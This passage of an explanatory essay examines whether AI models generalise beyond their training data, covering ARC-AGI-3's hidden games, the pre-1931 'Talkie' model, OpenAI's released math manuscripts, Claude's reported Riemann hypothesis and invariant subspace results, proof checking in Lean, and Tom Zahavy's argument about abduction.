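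The first puzzle also shows a weakness of counting actions. A player may need few actions because it learns very quickly or because it already knows the rules. Either could explain why GPT-6 Astra beat the median tester on 96% of levels. Human testers also bring experience, since many people have played video games, but no person has practised on millions of puzzles in the test's format.

### What hidden games can rule out

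ARC Prize stated that these games "can't be memorized" because the test set is hidden, when it announced an interim prize. This is true of the solutions, since a model cannot have stored the winning moves of a game that never left the foundation, and the replay trick that solves the published games does not work on the hidden ones. The foundation admits a small risk of leaks from the half of the hidden games it uses to test companies' models, because testing sends those games to the companies' servers. But nobody has reported such a leak, and one would be unlikely to explain high scores by models from several companies.

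The secret games still have features in common with games seen in training. One studio made them all, using the same grid, colours and small set of actions. The foundation checked that the games differ from one another. It treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Taken literally, this is lenient. If each separate solution takes 100 lines, two games are too similar only if a program of 100 lines or fewer solves both. Two games that need a 110-line program would pass, even though their solutions could share 90 lines.

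Entrants in the December competition knew the kind of game they would face and could design their systems around it. Faisal reports that the winning entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Fields Model finished 1.40 percentage points behind, according to its team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. These results are evidence that a system can learn rules in games it has never seen, but also that a system can score highly on hidden games without being built for general use.

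Whether success on a new game counts as out-of-distribution generalisation depends on what the model trained on. If a company generated thousands of similar games for training, a new game is close to a new level of CoinRun, and success is nearly same-source generalisation. If the model learned to explore and infer rules mainly from programming, mathematics and ordinary text, success is much stronger evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation. As with other tests of large models, outsiders know too little about the training data to tell which case applies.

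The scores show that a trained network can act on rules it did not meet in training. Each hidden game has its own arrangement of rules, and the models inferred enough of it during play to win, usually within a few dozen or a few hundred moves, with no adjustment to their weights for that game. Training may have given the models a set of likely rules and the habit of testing them. The scores are averages over games that were not designed to defeat a particular model, so they could hide weaknesses like KataGo's.

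All these games have a solution that their designers already know. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones.

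## Discoveries absent from the training text

Researchers can test in two ways whether a model can produce discoveries that its training text does not contain. They can train it only on text written before a known discovery and then ask it for that discovery, or they can give it a problem that nobody has solved.

### The transistor and relativity tests

The LessWrong post described at the beginning predicts that no successor of GPT-3 will ever design a transistor from text written in 1930 or earlier. The prediction applies even if the model has the correct values of the physical constants and far more computing power than anyone had in 1947, when physicists at Bell Labs built the first transistor.

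Demis Hassabis proposed a similar test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Both dates leave part of the answer in the training text. The LessWrong author acknowledges that a physicist had proposed one type of transistor by 1926. That physicist, Julius Lilienfeld, received a US patent on it in January 1930, so a model could pass the test by recalling the patent. Einstein had published the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, in 1907. Deriving general relativity from that principle would still be remarkable, since Einstein needed eight years and a mathematician's help to do it, but the model would have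 already read the founding idea.

### A language model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a language model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. In April 2026, the model was the largest such "vintage" model they knew of. Others include Ranke-4B and Machina Mirabilis.

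Researchers measured how foreign the world after 1930 is to Talkie by calculating how improbable the model rated nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. They expressed improbability in bits per byte. At one bit per byte, the probability halves, on average, with every character. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more improbable than those of earlier events. Improbability rose most for events in the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

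This measures how unfamiliar the descriptions are, not whether the model could have predicted the events. A sentence about television may be improbable only because of its vocabulary. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026), Talkie describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. These predictions are poor, but they may closely imitate what people wrote in 1930, which is what the model was trained to do.

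Programming is a better test of generalisation, because the training text predates digital computers. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few Python functions, then set them exercises from HumanEval, a standard programming test. A model had 100 attempts at each exercise and needed only one to be right. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct answer was either a simple one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

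In one exercise, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the function that decodes it, which differs from the example by one character, a minus sign in place of a plus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is hard to judge, because a model that made the right change only 3% of the time would still have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97^100) of passing at least once in 100 attempts. Even so, this is modest out-of-distribution generalisation, since the model wrote working code in a language that did not exist when its training text ended.

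The researchers also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on text from today's web. Talkie did worse than the twin on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did similarly well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Poor scans may explain part of the remaining gap. In controlled experiments, models trained on the output of conventional scanning software achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

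Keeping later text out was difficult, because library records contain wrong dates and old books come with modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered the text for anachronisms, but an earlier version of Talkie with 7 billion weights could still give details of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The larger version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The chat version was also indirectly exposed to modern text, because the team used Anthropic's Claude models to rate its answers and hold practice conversations with it.

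These leaks cast more doubt on a success than on a failure. If Talkie described a working transistor, its makers would have to show that the filter had removed every page about transistors.

### Why failure by a small model settles little

Levine and colleagues suggest several discoveries as targets for such models, including Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. They report no such discovery by Talkie. The modern twin's training text covers helicopters, computers and much else, yet nobody would expect a model of its size to make a discovery that surprises today's engineers. So if Talkie fails, the most likely reason is that it is a weak model, whatever the date of its text.

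Larger vintage models will help, but there may be too little surviving text from before 1931 for a fair test. In April 2026 the team was training a model at the level of GPT-3 (2020), and estimated that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT (2022). The models that have since solved open problems are far stronger.

People learn more from each page than neural networks do under current training methods. Einstein, as a sceptic might point out, read far fewer than a trillion words. But a system that learns slowly from text may still be able to go beyond it once it has learned enough.

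### What OpenAI's 722 manuscripts show

Researchers don't need to restrict the training text when they test a model on an open problem, because nobody has written the solution. This avoids the difficulty Sutton raised about the Olympiad problems, that nobody knows what the models had already seen. A few problems on a long list of open ones may have a forgotten solution in an old journal, but this is hardly possible for the famous ones.

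On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results, and the model had been given roughly 4,000 problems. The number of families is about 9% of the number of problems.

That figure is only a rough success rate. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, some families contain only partial progress on a problem, and OpenAI published only the manuscripts it judged significant enough. The manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

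The 4,000 attempts matter more for judging how reliable the model is than for judging whether it can surpass its data. A proof is either correct or not, so a single correct proof of an open statement is something the training text lacked, however many attempts failed. By contrast, picking the best few pictures out of thousands can make an image generator look more creative than it is, because no exact standard determines which pictures are good.

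According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating claims about single prompts as unverified until others can use the model to repeat the results. His doubt is about how much help the model had, not whether the theorems are new.

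### The Riemann hypothesis

A new theorem can come from old methods, so experts' prior expectations help in judging whether a proof needed new ideas. In a March 2026 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao of UCLA said mathematicians were "pretty sure" that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

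The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero only at points with a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some trivial exceptions. The real parts of these points limit how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. If none is greater than Θ, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is wrong by at most about x^Θ, ignoring a slowly growing factor. For x = 10^24, that is about 10^12 if Θ is 1/2.

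In August 2026, Claude proved a result about the zeros of the zeta function while trying and failing to prove the full Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic described the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' existing ideas. OpenAI's October release included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that no zero has a real part above 7/8. For x = 10^24, this allows an error of about 10^21 in estimating the number of primes up to x, a billion times larger than under the full hypothesis.

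Mathematicians who studied the quasi-Riemann proof found many familiar ideas in it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, says the proof uses many things people "had toyed with" but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. This resembles the third kind of transcendence described by Abreu and colleagues, in which a model combines knowledge from several sources to answer a question that none of them could.

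On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a wider family of functions. At first glance, Keating thought it used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. Those ingredients may still be known from other areas of mathematics. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques.

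The main obstacle is the proof's length. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Much of the length seems unnecessary. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, which is more than 200 times shorter and should make the ideas easier to find.

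IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the argument uses a chain of theta lifts, and that Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that the chain's length be the square root of a quantity X. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another, and number theorists have used such lifts for decades. This part of the proof therefore looks like a new use of a known tool, although one published detail isn't enough to characterise a proof of this size.

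According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Claude and Alpöge worked together for about six weeks, with Alpöge choosing directions and Claude proposing and developing arguments. The result is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do unaided than a proof from a single prompt would be. But Alpöge's guidance cannot explain the whole result, since he says that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he does not yet understand all the arguments.

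Hours after the announcement, a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI became public. Masullo had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. Datta notes that the draft still has gaps. If Masullo can fill them, the draft would count against the idea that Claude found something no person could have found in 2026, but it would not by itself show whether either proof needed new theory.

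### Counterexamples

Some of the AI results are counterexamples, which raise a different doubt. The Jacobian conjecture is, roughly, that polynomial functions of a certain kind can always be reversed. In July 2026, Claude disproved it by finding one that cannot. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg says in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that this "tells us essentially nothing", because there are a great many polynomials and machines can check far more of them than people can.

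Anthropic's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, published on December 2, is harder to dismiss in this way. An operator is a rule that turns each vector into another while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. For example, a rotation about a vertical axis keeps vertical vectors vertical and horizontal vectors horizontal, so the axis and the horizontal plane are both invariant. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace.

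Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction, which joins larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces with nilpotent operators. These operators turn every vector into zero if applied often enough. For example, the rule that turns (a, b, c) into (0, a, b) is nilpotent because applying it three times leaves only zeros. Small adjustments then make the sequence of operators approach a limit on the infinite-dimensional space, and this limit is the counterexample.

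On a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions, every operator has a non-trivial invariant subspace. Under the nilpotent rule above, the vectors whose first entry is zero form one such subspace. So no finite stage of the construction can be a counterexample, and a computer could not have found the answer by testing finite candidates. Claude needed an argument that rules out every non-trivial closed subspace of the limit at once.

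The nilpotent operators, small perturbations and limits used in the proof are nonetheless textbook tools. Mathematicians also already had counterexamples for some Banach spaces, a broader class that need not have a notion of angle. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirms that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces and not merely Banach spaces, and that the proof passed three separate checkers. Claude seems to have arranged known tools in a way that works where people had failed for decades. That goes beyond the training data and is much harder than recombining colours and shapes, but it does not require a new kind of mathematical object.

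### What checking and search contribute

A program like Lean can check whether such a proof is correct without understanding its ideas. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of the program, the kernel, checks each step against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, as they did in the audit of the invariant subspace proof.

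DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean for training as well as for checking proofs. It applied AlphaZero's method to proofs, with Lean in place of the rules of the game. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is the next step, and a finished proof is a win. In a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, the first move might be to write the numbers as 2k and 2m. Their sum is then 2(k + m), which is even, so the proof is complete. If the program instead tried a step that treated every even number as a multiple of four, Lean would reject it.

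As in AlphaZero, a trained network guides the search, because search alone could not find long proofs. With 30 plausible steps at each point, there are 30^20, or about 3 × 10^29, possible sequences of 20 steps. The network must have learned which steps are promising, and must be able to apply this knowledge to statements it has not seen.

Proving a theorem involves no opponent, so AlphaProof cannot get suitably difficult practice just by playing itself. One remedy, described in *LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026), is to invent variations of a hard problem and learn to solve them. This helped AlphaProof reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

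A proof checker such as Lean lets a system learn from rare successes. If only one attempt in 500 is right, the checker can identify it among 499 wrong proofs that may look just as convincing to a person. This is the evaluation that Sutton says purely generative models lack, and it gives the system information that no human text contained. However, Lean only checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. It cannot check whether a premise is true of the physical world, and Zahavy argues that language models fail at finding premises that are.

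### Zahavy's argument about axioms

Tom Zahavy, a DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, distinguishes three forms of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all the beans in a bag are white, then any beans taken from it are white. Induction infers that rule from many beans drawn from the bag. Abduction starts with a surprising fact, such as white beans on the floor, and proposes an explanation. According to Zahavy, language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but they are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that science needs.

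Before Einstein developed general relativity, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every measurement. Experiments had shown that an object's resistance to acceleration matches its weight to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a slight shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein could not deduce the equivalence principle either, because it was one of his premises. He reached it by imagining that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and Zahavy argues that this took a physical intuition that text does not provide.

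Zahavy concedes that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity, and even find the mistake that led Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to reject nearly correct equations in 1913. Zahavy proposes that AI systems could form such assumptions using world models, which are simulated environments where a system can act and observe the consequences.

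The mathematical results are compatible with the central claim. The invariant subspace proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and the reviewers of the Riemann proof found no added assumptions. Zahavy also says the proposal is meant for physics, although the need for an abductive jump is supposed to apply everywhere. In mathematics, the nearest equivalent to a new axiom is usually a new concept. If the Riemann proof contains one, it will be hard to maintain that language models cannot make such jumps in mathematics.

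But finding a proof takes more than deduction. Although each step in the finished proof follows from earlier ones, the rules of logic don't determine which operator to construct or how long a chain of theta lifts should be. Claude had to propose something from which the desired result would follow, which is close to abduction as Zahavy defines it.

Unfamiliar games provide more direct evidence. Zahavy says that the earlier ARC puzzles require an abductive leap, because the solver must find the best explanation of a few examples. Models later worked out the hidden rules of ARC-AGI-3's games, partly by acting and observing the results, so by that standard they were capable of abduction. This counts against the claim that language models are incapable of abduction by their structure, but the games' worlds were small and artificial, so it does not show that a model could find a new law of physics.

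The argument about prediction errors is also incomplete because a trained model can propose a hypothesis without any new error to correct, even though a network needs errors to adjust its weights during training. Zahavy accepts that a model could notice the conflict between Newton's physics and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which was part of Einstein's motivation. Whether it could then think of the equivalence principle is an empirical question about machines, which we cannot settle from one historical case.

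Testing a strong model trained only on text from before 1907 could answer this question. Hassabis's cut-off of 1911 would be too late because the equivalence principle was already in print, and Zahavy accepts that a model might work out the rest from there.
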